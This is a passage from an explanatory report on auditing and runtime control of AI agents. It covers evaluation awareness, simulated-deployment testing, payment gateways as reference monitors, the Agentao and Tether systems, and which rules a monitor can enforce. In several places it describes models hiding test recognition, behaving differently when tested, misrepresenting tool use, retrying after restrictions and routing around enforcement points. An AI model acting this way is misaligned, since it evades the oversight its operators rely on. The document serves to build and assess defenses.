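A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, 45.5%. Yet the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Reviewers who counted only these unprompted remarks would have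 concluded that awareness was declining.

Developers' reports on their newest models also raise the problem of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. It described Claude Mythos 5's rates of awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra can show. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

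Whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is much less certain, and this is the weakest part of the premise. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic engineers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less inclined to mention being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. Donnelly and colleagues cite weaker results from Knecht and others, who found that adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Anthropic judged the effects on Claude Opus 4.8 to be "only modest", though worth watching. The effect seems to differ between models, so a reviewer cannot assume that a reassuring result for one model holds for another.

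The reviewer also cannot yet look inside the model to check whether it has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity, without using any information about the sign. None reliably identified the answers that would contain it. The trained model depended heavily on exam-like cues. In one set-up it marked 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and none on AgentHarm, a set of tasks for agents. Models may therefore be less likely to recognise tests that resemble ordinary work.

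OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method based on that idea. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then count misbehaviour in the replies and use the rate as a forecast for the released model. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, against 5.4% of real ones. The forecasts were usually good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

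To test agents, the method has to simulate the outside world so that an untested model doesn't make real payments. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate tool responses, and gave it the original trajectory, the program files as they were at the time and past tool responses. When another model had to tell simulated runs from real ones, it picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With a simulator that lacked these materials, the figure was 11.6%. This is strong evidence that reviewers can make tests realistic, at least when they have records of a similar agent's work. The method does not yet cover slow or rare failures, because it simulates only the next turn in a conversation and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

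### How quickly a review goes out of date

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the pace of change and the pace of review interact. Suppose that changes serious enough to void a review arrive at random, at an average rate r, and that reviews take place at regular intervals T. The chance that no such change has arrived by a time s after the review is e^(−rs). Averaging this over the interval from one review to the next gives the share of time for which the company has a valid review:

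coverage = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

| Time between reviews | Coverage with one voiding change a week | Coverage with one voiding change a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 2% | 25% |
| A quarter | 8% | 63% |
| A month | 23% | 85% |
| A week | 63% | 96% |
| A day | 93% | over 99% |

If a change that voids a review occurs every week, a yearly review stays valid for one week on average, and the company has no valid review for the other 51. Changing the time between reviews barely affects this average until reviews are about as frequent as these changes. To have a valid review 90% of the time, the company needs reviews about five times as often as the changes occur.

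No one has published a measurement of r for working agents, and the rate of one a week is an assumption. Model releases alone suggest that one a quarter is plausible. The four GPT-5 releases that Williams and colleagues studied came out within about seven months, so an agent that followed them would have changed models three times between two yearly audits. Whether each change would void a review depends on what the review found.

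Several of the model's assumptions make the result too pessimistic. The model assumes that changes are independent, but companies often install updates together, and ten updates on one night void a review only once. It also assumes that each change voids the whole review, but a new email tool leaves the finding about the payment gateway intact. Finally, it assumes that reviews follow a fixed schedule, but a company does better than any such schedule if it knows about a change and reviews the agent straight afterwards.

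Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that reviews take no time. If a real review takes two weeks and changes that void it average one a week, the chance that the reviewed version is still current when the reviewers sign is e^(−2), or about 14%. The model also assumes that each review is correct when new, which conflicts with the premises about sequences and test recognition. Finally, coverage measures whether the company has valid evidence about its agent, not whether the agent is safe. The agent may work perfectly well in an uncovered week.

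The table also shows that whether changes outpace reviews depends on how often the reviews happen, and they need not be yearly. Automated tests can run every night, and daily reviews would keep coverage above 90% even with weekly changes. A nightly run can repeat the invoice tests, but that is only part of a review. People still have to judge whether the payment limit makes sense and whether anyone is on duty when the gateway holds a payment. Changes therefore outpace reviews that need people to investigate and decide, but often not the parts that a company can automate.

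### Five replies

The company could freeze the agent by keeping the same model, prompt and tools and deleting its notes each night. This prevents most changes in the agent itself if the model's provider agrees to keep that version available. But the company loses whatever was useful in the notes, and the agent keeps its faults. A forgery that fools it in June will fool it again until someone unfreezes it. Suppliers and fraudsters also keep changing, so the March tests still become less representative of real conditions.

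**Reviewing again after every change** works well for changes that the company makes itself, and it is broadly what the EU's AI Act requires after a substantial modification of a high-risk system. It fails when nobody notices the change, for example when a fraudster switches tactics. It is also impractical for memory, because the accounts agent changes its notes dozens of times a day. The company would have to decide which changes require a new review, and a wrong decision could leave it with an approval that no longer applies.

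A regulator can approve a range of changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried with medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at a point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so later changes generally need a further submission. That fits poorly with AI software that its makers intend to update, so in 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes the modifications it expects to make and how it will assess them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software. Once the agency has authorised a plan along with the device, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new application for each. According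 to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025), the maker must implement those changes exactly as planned, and some modifications still require a new submission.

A plan for the accounts agent might let the company install a new model with the same tools and credentials as before, once the model has passed the full set of invoice tests. The agent could update its notes on invoice formats without a check, but a changed account number would need a phone call to the supplier. The plan would not cover giving the agent power to issue refunds. Such a plan works well for changes that the company can foresee and test. It doesn't help with a new kind of fraud, and an approved update can still be unsafe if the tests miss a problem. Most makers of AI-enabled devices also do not use these plans, according to a research letter by Dabek and colleagues reported in Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization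 among AI-enabled devices*.

Reviewers could test agents over longer trajectories. OpenAI's experience supports this, and tests built from real failures are probably the most valuable kind, but the testing is slow. Suppose each run simulates a working week and can't go faster than the agent does in real life. To bound the failure rate at 1%, reviewers need 300 runs without a failure. With 30 copies running in parallel, that takes ten weeks, and the live agent may have changed several times by then. Replaying recorded work would be faster, but it would leave out how suppliers and fraudsters would have reacted to the new agent's actions.

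The strongest reply is to review the controls instead of the behaviour. If the gateway adds up payments correctly and the agent has no other route to the bank, the weekly limit holds for any model, any notes and any sequence of actions, whether or not the agent recognises a test. The gateway's code may stay the same for years, so a careful review of it can stay valid that long.

The reply has two limits. First, a control protects only against harms that someone has written a rule for. The weekly limit, for example, allows a payment of 4,000 euros for goods that never arrived. Second, a finding about a control depends on an assumption about the agent. OpenAI's restrictions were adequate for models that gave up when blocked, but not for one that kept trying. Similarly, the finding that "the agent has no other route to the bank" may mean only that last year's agent did not find one. Reviewers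 should therefore recheck the controls when the company installs a more capable model, even if the controls have not changed.

### Which premises survive

Agents clearly change after a review, but how much a change matters depends on the finding. A finding about how the agent handles forged invoices could stop being true after a new model or a single bad note, while the finding that the gateway enforces the weekly limit could remain true through several model changes. The agent's surroundings also change, and this is the hardest problem to avoid, because freezing the agent does not prevent it and fraudsters do not announce when they change methods.

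The claim about sequences holds only for those that are rare, deliberate or very long. Sampling works for everyday sequences. Similarly, tests in general do differ from real use, as OpenAI's long-running model demonstrated, but simulations based on real records can narrow the gap considerably. It is well established that models can recognise conventional tests, but not that this seriously distorts most results. For now, reviewers have to treat this recognition as a reason for wider margins.

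The claim about speed generalizes least well. It holds for yearly audits of agents that change every few weeks and for any agent whose memory changes hourly, but not where the company can automate the relevant tests or rely on a control that seldom changes. So in September the finance director can still rely on much of what the March review established about the gateway and the agent's credentials, but she should be far less sure that the agent still catches forged invoices.

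## How runtime enforcement intercepts an action

In computer security, a component like the payment gateway, which applies the same rules whatever the model proposes, is called a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the report of a panel advising the US Air Force, recommended building on this idea so that people with different security clearances could safely share one computer.

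The panel assumed that a user might be hostile and able to write any program. Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, similarly argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that security designers should treat an agent's language model as untrusted, because language models do not reliably tell commands from data. AWS therefore puts the check between the model and its tools.

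### The reference monitor's three requirements

Anderson requires the checking mechanism to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to analyse and test completely. For the accounts agent, this means that every payment goes through the gateway, that the agent cannot edit the gateway's code, rules or stored totals, and that a reviewer can read the whole program and establish what it does. If a month-end script is exempt and may send payments directly to the bank, it becomes part of the security system, and protecting and verifying it takes more work than the exemption saves.

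Anderson illustrates failure with a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but mostly suspended this check while the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system could not be trusted as the reference monitor in those cases, because it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. A modern agent harness is open to the same criticism if it is large and its developers change it every week, while a small payment gateway is much easier to verify.

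The concept assumes that the system knows who is making each request, and that communications and equipment are secure. A thief with the accounts agent's access token would therefore get the same decisions from the gateway as the agent does.

Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) also apply to runtime enforcement. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorized. Fail-safe defaults means denying access unless a rule permits it, so the system refuses actions that nobody anticipated.

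### Deciding and enforcing

The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* separates the specification of who may do what from the mechanism that enforces it. Current agent platforms often split the mechanism into two components. The enforcement point stops the action and waits while the other component evaluates the policies and returns a decision. In AWS's product, a gateway holds the tool call while an engine for Cedar, the company's policy language, decides whether to allow it.

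This division lets the finance department change a limit without editing the code that connects to the bank. The same engine can also serve both the payment gateway and the email gateway, which keeps their rules consistent. However, the division also adds a connection that can fail and a program that needs protection.

A policy decision constrains an agent only if an enforcement point applies it. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent asks for a decision but could act without one, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without a decision. It can be hard to tell from a product description which kind a system provides. In the system that Kaptein's own company, Kyvvu, is developing, agents call the policy engine before each step. Whether that is enforcement depends on who controls the code that makes the call, and on whether the agent can reach its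 tools without going through that code.

### One payment from proposal to log

Take the payment of 4,000 euros that the gateway held in May, to a supplier that had already received 7,000 that week.

1. **Proposal.** The model writes a tool call that names the payment function, the supplier, the amount and the invoice. Nothing has happened at the bank yet.
2. **Interception.** The harness passes the call to the gateway, which alone holds the key to the bank. The gateway checks that the function exists and that the amount is a positive number. It returns a malformed request to the model as an error.
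3. **Lookup.** The gateway identifies the agent by its credential. From its own records it takes the supplier's registered account number and the governance state, meaning the stored facts about earlier actions. Here that is the week's total of 7,000 euros.
4. **Decision.** The policy engine adds the new payment, gets 11,000, and answers that a human must approve. The gateway shows a manager the invoice, the supplier and the total.
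5. **Effect.** The manager approves. The gateway checks that nothing relevant has changed, then sends the order to the bank.
6. **Log entry.** The gateway has already recorded the decision and the start of the payment. It now adds the bank's answer and returns the result to the model.

The lookup is easy to get wrong because the gateway can trust some facts in a request more than others. AWS gives the example of a bulk discount for premium customers. The customer's status comes from a signed identity token that the model cannot alter, but the model supplies the order quantity. The policy can restrict the quantity to allowed values but cannot check whether it is correct. Similarly, the accounts agent could write in its request that a manager has already approved the payment. The gateway should ignore this claim and look for the approval in its own records.

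*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a similar cycle in detail. Agentao is an open-source harness by researchers at Chinese public security institutions. The model proposes tool calls, and the harness allows each one, refuses it or asks a person. For every call that runs, the log must record the decision, the start and the end, in that order. If the program crashes after starting a payment, the log will have no end entry for it, and someone will need to ask the bank what happened.

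Agentao checks each action against its rules in a fixed order. It first blocks actions on a list of unsafe operations, anything that makes changes while the agent is in read-only mode, and anything forbidden for the current run. It then checks the rules of the host (the application in which the agent runs) and the presets for the agent's permission mode, and applies the first one that matches. If nothing matches, a call to a tool marked as needing confirmation goes to a person, and a call to any other registered tool runs. A developer who connects a payment tool and forgets to mark it may therefore let the agent use it without confirmation. AWS's gateway has a safer default because it blocks every action unless a policy permits it.

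The published algorithm has another gap that matters for spending limits. It decides on all the calls in a turn before running any of them, and updates the stored state only afterwards. Suppose the supplier has received 7,000 euros and the model proposes two payments of 2,000 in the same turn. Each would bring the total to 9,000, so both pass, and the supplier ends the week with 11,000, which is over the limit. A payment gateway can prevent this by reserving the money as soon as it approves a payment. Jin and colleagues had files and support tickets in mind, so anyone using the design for payments would need to change it.

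One of their examples also shows how a rule can rely on the wrong fact. An agent that answers customers may send a reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that value with its request. A model following a malicious instruction can write 0.95, and the rule will allow the reply.

Jin and colleagues give a clear and useful description of the cycle. They claim no formal guarantee of safety and report no measurements of how well Agentao works, so their paper is not evidence that the cycle stops attacks.

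### Five possible outcomes

Allowing an action is the simplest outcome, and it should be the most common if the rules fit the work.

A refusal leaves the agent running, and the agent may try something else. Agentao therefore returns a message telling the model not to attempt a refused action by other means. The model can ignore that instruction, and OpenAI's long-running model showed that some agents keep trying after meeting a restriction. The gateway should count refusals, because ten in an hour may mean that the agent has gone wrong or that someone is manipulating it.

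The gateway can also alter an action. If a forged invoice gives a new account number, the gateway can substitute the one in the supplier register. It has to report the change to the model, or the agent will write the forged number into its notes as the one that worked. Some alterations satisfy the rule but create another problem, such as cutting a 4,000-euro payment to 3,000, which would keep this supplier within the limit but leave an invoice partly unpaid.

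Asking a person suspends the action until someone answers. In an unattended run at night there may be nobody to ask, so the company has to decide in advance whether the payment waits or fails. Jin and colleagues recommend that such runs have fixed permissions, a step limit and conspicuous failure reports.

The last outcome is to end the session, which is what Kaptein and colleagues mean by blocking. The engine prevents the action, stops the task and alerts someone. This makes sense when the agent appears to have started working for a fraudster, but is excessive for a mistyped invoice number. Queued jobs and other sessions keep running unless the gateway also revokes the agent's credential.

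### Where the check can sit

A company can put a check in four places, and the information available differs in each.

| Place | Information available | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework (the harness) | The conversation, the proposed call and the earlier steps of the session | Code that the agent runs outside the framework |
| Tool gateway | The typed request, the agent's identity and requests from other agents | Requests that reach the tool by another route; often the conversation behind a request |
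| Operating system or sandbox | Files, processes and network connections of any program the agent starts | The business meaning of an action; tools that run on other machines |
| The resource itself, such as the bank | Every request that arrives, by any route | What the agent read earlier and why it made the request |

Kaptein and colleagues treat the choice among several such places as an engineering detail, provided that no action can avoid the check. That condition is hard to meet, and how an agent might avoid the check depends on where it is placed. An agent can bypass a check in the harness if it can write a script that calls the bank directly. The bank's own limits also cover that script, but the bank has no information about invoices and may be unable to distinguish the agent from a clerk who uses the same account.

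Enforcing the rule about customer data requires information from both the harness, which has a record that the agent read customer data, and the email gateway, which has the outgoing message. One of them has to send its information to the other, or both have to report to a shared policy engine.

The gateway is probably the best single place to check payments, because the amount and the supplier arrive there in a fixed form. A modest daily limit at the bank is an easy second check. It would also apply to payments that bypassed the gateway, but it could not distinguish one supplier's invoices from another's.

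### Command lines and generated code

A payment function takes a supplier, an amount and an invoice number, and a policy can refer to each of them, but a general command-line tool takes any text that the computer can run. The accounts agent might ask to run a script called "month_end", which could add up invoices or send the customer list to a stranger. The name doesn't show which, and even reading the script may not, because a script can assemble an address while it runs. Kaptein and colleagues count this as an open problem. A policy engine that treats the script as one step misses what the script does within it.

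This difficulty predates AI agents. Anderson thought a secure system was feasible on existing computers if users could only query a database, but he considered the available systems impossible to certify once users could write general programs.

One solution is to restrict what the agent can write. *Runtime Policy Enforcement for Agentic AI Systems*, from the data security vendor Kiteworks, describes such a system. AWS's Rex, released in May 2026, runs scripts in a small language that cannot access the operating system directly. A script can reach a file or the network only through functions supplied with Rex, and Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy before running it. This turns a script back into a series of typed requests, but the agent can no longer use ordinary programs.

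By contrast, *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent run ordinary programs. The system, built mainly at Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds outgoing network traffic. Tether uses these records to describe what the command did in terms of 11 basic actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits the actions, Tether applies the file changes to the real system and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

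In the main example for Tether, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule that checks only the command's text can't permit one and refuse the other. Tether instead attaches a sensitivity label to each file. When the agent copies the inventory over the report, the report takes on the inventory's "sensitive" label, and the second upload fails. Extra copies in between don't change the result, because the label follows the data through each of them.

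The recorded requests do not always show which data a program used, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. An agent that searches a whole disk for a word will also open confidential files, and Tether may then block the agent's later actions even if the agent never used the contents of those files.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two collections of software and system administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). These are good results for one policy across many tasks, but the 344 included only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other require an understanding of content that no formal monitor has, for example when an agent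 makes a malicious change to code it is allowed to edit. They also refined the policy by trying it on runs from these collections, so false alarms may be more common on unfamiliar work.

The design meets Anderson's third requirement only in part. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that their policy keeps seven security properties over any sequence of the basic actions. They tested the part that translates a program's behaviour into those actions, but did not prove it correct. An attacking agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version, partly because of gaps in the tracing, and in none against the third version. Anderson argued that such exercises leave a system's security unknown even when expert attackers fail to break it, because the result depends on how good the attackers were.

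Tether suits files better than payments. It can discard a changed file, but once it has released a request to a bank, discarding the rest of the command won't reverse the payment. The prototype can also read encrypted web traffic only when it goes to services its developers simulated. The accounts agent would still need a payment gateway, with something like Tether around any scripts it runs.

### What commercial platforms offer

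Companies can now buy much of this. AWS's gateway checks each tool call against the company's policies and hides tools that the policies never allow. Cedar evaluates each request separately, but InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that the gateway now supports Dogwood, a language whose rules can also refer to earlier tool calls. Enforcing the weekly payment limit requires such rules or a gateway that supplies the running total.

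Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) describes a policy engine in its Foundry platform that combines fixed rules, trained classifiers and judgments by language models. Administrators can also restrict the tools that agents use and the outside addresses they contact. A buyer should ask which method enforces each rule, because a language model, unlike a fixed rule, may give different answers to the same request.

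Sistla and colleagues compare several sandbox products with their own system. They say that NVIDIA's OpenShell restricts files and network addresses but doesn't keep track of earlier actions, and that AWS's Strands Box combines a sandbox with Dogwood but controls only its built-in command line and Python. Because these products compete with theirs, a buyer should check the claims against the products themselves. The accounts of AgentCore and Foundry also come from the companies that sell them, and neither includes a failure rate for the checks.

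### How enforcement differs from other safeguards

Companies use several other safeguards with agents, and Kaptein and colleagues consider all of them useful but incomplete. The safeguards differ in what they prevent and what they only make less frequent.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it only makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Nothing | Any behaviour the instructions discourage |
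| Static access control | Whole categories of action, such as all email | Misuse of the permissions that remain |
| Content filter outside the agent | Messages that match a fixed pattern | Leaks in an unexpected form |
| Checks in the agent's own code | Ordinary mistakes, while the code is intact | Actions by an agent that can change or avoid the code |
| Human approval | An action that a person rejects while the system holds it | Errors that a hurried person overlooks |
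| Runtime enforcement | Actions that a rule forbids and that pass through the enforcement point | Harm that no rule describes |

An instruction such as "never email customer data" can work most of the time, and it applies to situations that no programmer foresaw. It also reduces the load on the gateway, because an agent that follows it proposes fewer forbidden actions. But the instruction can't block an action if the model doesn't follow it.

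Static access control is a form of enforcement, and for some risks it is enough. If the accounts agent never needs to delete supplier records, removing that permission is simpler and more reliable than writing a policy about deletion. Static access control fails when an agent needs two permissions that are dangerous together, such as reading customer records and sending email.

A content filter can find a customer number in an email, but it may miss the same number written out in words. It also cannot determine where harmless-looking text came from. Some filters use a language model as the judge, which catches more varied wording but is less consistent. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a checker of this kind for programming agents, stopped 91.6% of the 344 harmful runs in Sistla and colleagues' comparison. However, it could assess intentions that Tether cannot represent.

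When checks run in the agent's own code, it matters who can change that code. Agentao runs in the same software as the agent's main loop and assumes that nobody has compromised the harness. That assumption is reasonable if the agent can only call typed tools. If the agent also has a command line under the same user account, it may be able to edit the file that contains its rules, unless the operating system or a sandbox prevents this.

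Human approval is the only safeguard that can apply judgment to a case nobody anticipated, but people can review only a limited number of requests. If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and 1% need approval, someone must answer 100 requests, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. AWS warns of approval fatigue, and Kaptein and colleagues note that a reviewer with too much to read and too little time may simply approve everything. The rules that select cases for approval therefore affect how useful the approvals are. For the weekly limit, a threshold that sends a manager three requests a day would help by leaving time to open the invoices.

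### Keys, failures and delays

The agent must not hold the keys to the resources it uses. If the accounts agent has the bank's key in its files, a script can make payments without going through the gateway, so the policies apply only if the agent chooses to use the gateway. The agent should have a credential that only lets it send requests to the gateway, which then uses its own key at the bank. Anthropic's vault for access tokens follows the same principle.

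The company also has to decide what happens when the checker is down. It can let actions through unchecked (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where a regulator requires the control, and say that a check that takes too long should also end in refusal. For payments this is clearly right, since a supplier can usually wait a day and stolen money may be gone for good. However, failing closed means that anyone who can crash the checker can stop all payments, and staff facing angry suppliers will want a way around it. Spare capacity and a manual procedure with its own limits make that pressure easier to resist.

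A failure in the middle of a payment is harder to handle. If the connection drops after the gateway has sent the order, the gateway has no record of whether the bank carried it out. Refusing the payment will not undo it if the bank has already made it, and sending the order again may pay the supplier twice. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique number so the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat.

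Checking simple rules rarely causes serious delay. Kaptein and colleagues expect the checks to take little time compared with the language model, though they give no measurements. Siddique, in *Running AI Agent Governance on AWS, No Azure Required*, puts the checks in Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit at under a millisecond. His article is promotional, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Checks on whole programs take longer. Sistla and colleagues report that their tracing method slowed their experiments, and they suggest faster methods for future versions.

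The longest delays come from people, and an approval can become outdated during them. For example, a manager approves a payment at ten, the supplier reports at eleven that someone has hacked its email account, and the payment goes out at noon. Agentao's published algorithm runs a call once a person has confirmed it, without repeating the policy check. That is fine if the person confirms within seconds, but risky if they take hours. A safer gateway ties each approval to the exact supplier, account number and amount, gives it an expiry time, and checks the rules again just before payment. The scripted replay by Bhadane and colleagues shows what such a second check can catch. A short interval still remains between the last check and the bank's action, which only the bank could eliminate.

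### Complete mediation as an assumption

Every guarantee so far depends on the agent having no route around the enforcement point. Kaptein and colleagues call this "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". AWS likewise says its enforcement covers the tool traffic routed through its gateway, but a company can easily leave some traffic out. The policy engine has no record of actions that never reached it, so it cannot detect the omission, and its log will show no gap.

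The company therefore has to check the installation separately from the policies. Staff can start by listing every credential the bank accepts and who or what holds each one. They can configure the network so that the bank accepts connections only from the gateway. They can then test the setup by running a script in the agent's sandbox that tries to reach the bank, the customer database and an outside email server directly. If any attempt succeeds, the installation has a gap, even if every policy is correct.

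Microsoft offers a dashboard that reports whether the required controls are in place across a company's agents. It would help a company find an agent that somebody deployed without a gateway, but it doesn't establish that the controls cover every route, because an old key in a forgotten file may not appear in any inventory.

The company should repeat the checks before it turns on a new tool, because the tool may give the agent another route around the gateway. For example, if the company connects the agent to an accounting program that can issue payments, the agent can pay suppliers without sending a request to the gateway. The company should also keep comparing its records with the bank's statements each night to find payments made through routes the checks miss, although it would find them only after the money had left.

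## Which rules can be enforced while an agent runs

Even if every payment goes through the gateway, the gateway can enforce only some rules. It can easily enforce "Never pay without approval", but it cannot enforce "Answer every supplier eventually" because it can only refuse actions. Whether a rule can be enforced depends on its logical form as well as on the software. Computer scientists worked out much of the boundary between enforceable and unenforceable rules long before companies used language models as agents.

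### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls are examples. Such a monitor has information about the steps so far and the proposed next one, but not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

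Schneider showed that a rule must meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it:

- The rule applies to each run separately, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that follows can repair it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

The second condition is needed because a program may stop at any point. If a monitor allows a violation because a later step could repair it, that step may never happen.

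Rules that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Informally, a safety property states that some particular bad thing never happens. The term is technical and covers trivial rules as well as vital ones.

"Never pay without approval" is a safety property because the violation occurs when the agent makes an unapproved payment, and a manager's approval the next day does not undo it. If the rule instead required every payment to be approved eventually, an unapproved payment would not yet break it, and a gateway that refused the payment might stop work that would have complied. A halting monitor therefore cannot enforce this version exactly, although it can enforce the first.

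The weekly limit is also a safety property, although it depends on earlier payments. Basin (2012), which refines Schneider's theory, also classifies access rules that depend on history as enforceable. To apply such a rule, the monitor keeps a summary of the past, called its state, and updates it at each step. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which only requires the monitor to record whether the program has read one. The weekly limit requires a running total for each supplier. Some rules would need storage that grows forever, but Schneider expected practical ones to need little.

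An agent that does nothing complies with both of the company's rules, and a gateway that refuses all payments enforces the weekly limit perfectly. The company therefore has to measure separately whether its suppliers get paid.

In practice, the gateway usually refuses one payment and lets the agent continue. Schneider found that letting a monitor choose between refusing an action and halting the agent does not expand the range of rules it can enforce.

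### Deadlines and unanswered suppliers

"Eventually answer every supplier" is a liveness property, which means that any finite record can still be continued in a way that complies. An email that has waited for a month may be answered tomorrow, so the monitor can never establish a violation. Halting the agent wouldn't help, because it would then answer no one. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

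Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property. If the agent must answer every supplier within five days, it fails at a definite moment, and no later answer can undo the failure. But a halting monitor still can't enforce the rule, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the agent. Schneider uses a deadline of this kind to show that some safety properties are unenforceable.

The monitor could enforce the deadline if it were counted in the agent's actions instead of days. It could stop an agent that had taken 50 actions without answering, but the supplier would still be waiting. The company would do better to have a program alert a member of staff on the fourth day. This is monitoring rather than enforcement, and it works only if that person then writes to the supplier.

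### Monitors that hold back or add actions

A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) described monitors that can also suppress an action without ending the program, or insert an action of their own. Two years later, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, they proved that such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. By their definition, a monitor enforces a rule if its output always obeys the rule and it leaves unchanged any run that already does.

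Suppose the company requires a matching entry in its accounts for every payment, and the agent normally pays first and writes the entry afterwards. The record breaks the rule after the payment, but the entry repairs it, so the rule is not a safety property. A halting monitor would have to refuse the payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment back, let the agent continue as if it had gone through, and release the payment and the entry together once the entry arrives. If the entry never arrives, the automaton never releases the payment. Databases use the same method to ensure that a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all.

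Ligatti and colleagues use the term "renewal properties" for the rules that this method can enforce. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when it returns to a compliant state infinitely many times. At each return, the monitor can release what it has held back.

"Eventually answer every supplier" generally fails this test as well. Ligatti and colleagues show why with a program that must close every resource it opens, but always opens the next one before closing the last. It eventually closes each resource, but after the first step at least one is always open. The same problem arises in an accounts department if a new email always arrives before the agent has answered the previous one. A monitor that waited for a moment with no unanswered emails would hold back the agent's actions forever.

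A monitor can also hold an action back only if the agent can continue without the action's real result. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs the reply to an email. The monitor must send the email to get a real reply, and it can't take the email back afterwards. If the entry in the accounts must include the bank's reference number, the agent can't write the entry until the bank has received the payment. Delaying some actions also changes their effect. Finally, a monitor can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have.

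Inserting actions can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. If the email gateway sent every supplier an automatic acknowledgement on the fifth day, and the company counted this as an answer, the rule would hold, but a supplier who had asked why an invoice was unpaid would still not know.

### Leaks that no single trajectory can settle

The company's other rule, that customer data may not leave the company, is harder to enforce than the weekly limit. Suppose the agent reads that a hospital has cancelled its orders, then emails a supplier to postpone a delivery without mentioning the hospital. Whether the email reveals the cancellation depends partly on whether the agent would have sent the same email if the hospital had not cancelled. The trajectory doesn't contain that information, because it includes only what the agent did after reading about the cancellation.

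Schneider calls this kind of rule an information-flow policy and notes that it concerns a whole set of possible runs. It therefore fails the condition that a rule must apply to each run separately, and more logging would not change that. Reviewers can investigate such leaks before release by running the agent many times on invoices that differ only in the customer data and comparing the emails. A gateway cannot make this comparison because it checks only one run at a time.

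A gateway can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak but also blocks some harmless behaviour. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file is one example, but it would be far too strict for the accounts agent. Many invoices list customers, so the agent could not email any supplier after opening its first such invoice of the day. The company needs a rule that distinguishes between emails, and it will have to accept some leaks, some blocked work or both.

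### A function that scores each action

Kaptein and colleagues offer a general form for rules that depend on an agent's history. Each policy is a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its owner and registered purpose. P is the trajectory so far, and s* is the agent's proposed action. Σ is the shared governance state, which covers facts that the agent's own trajectory may not contain, such as what other agents have done. The result is supposed to be the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy.

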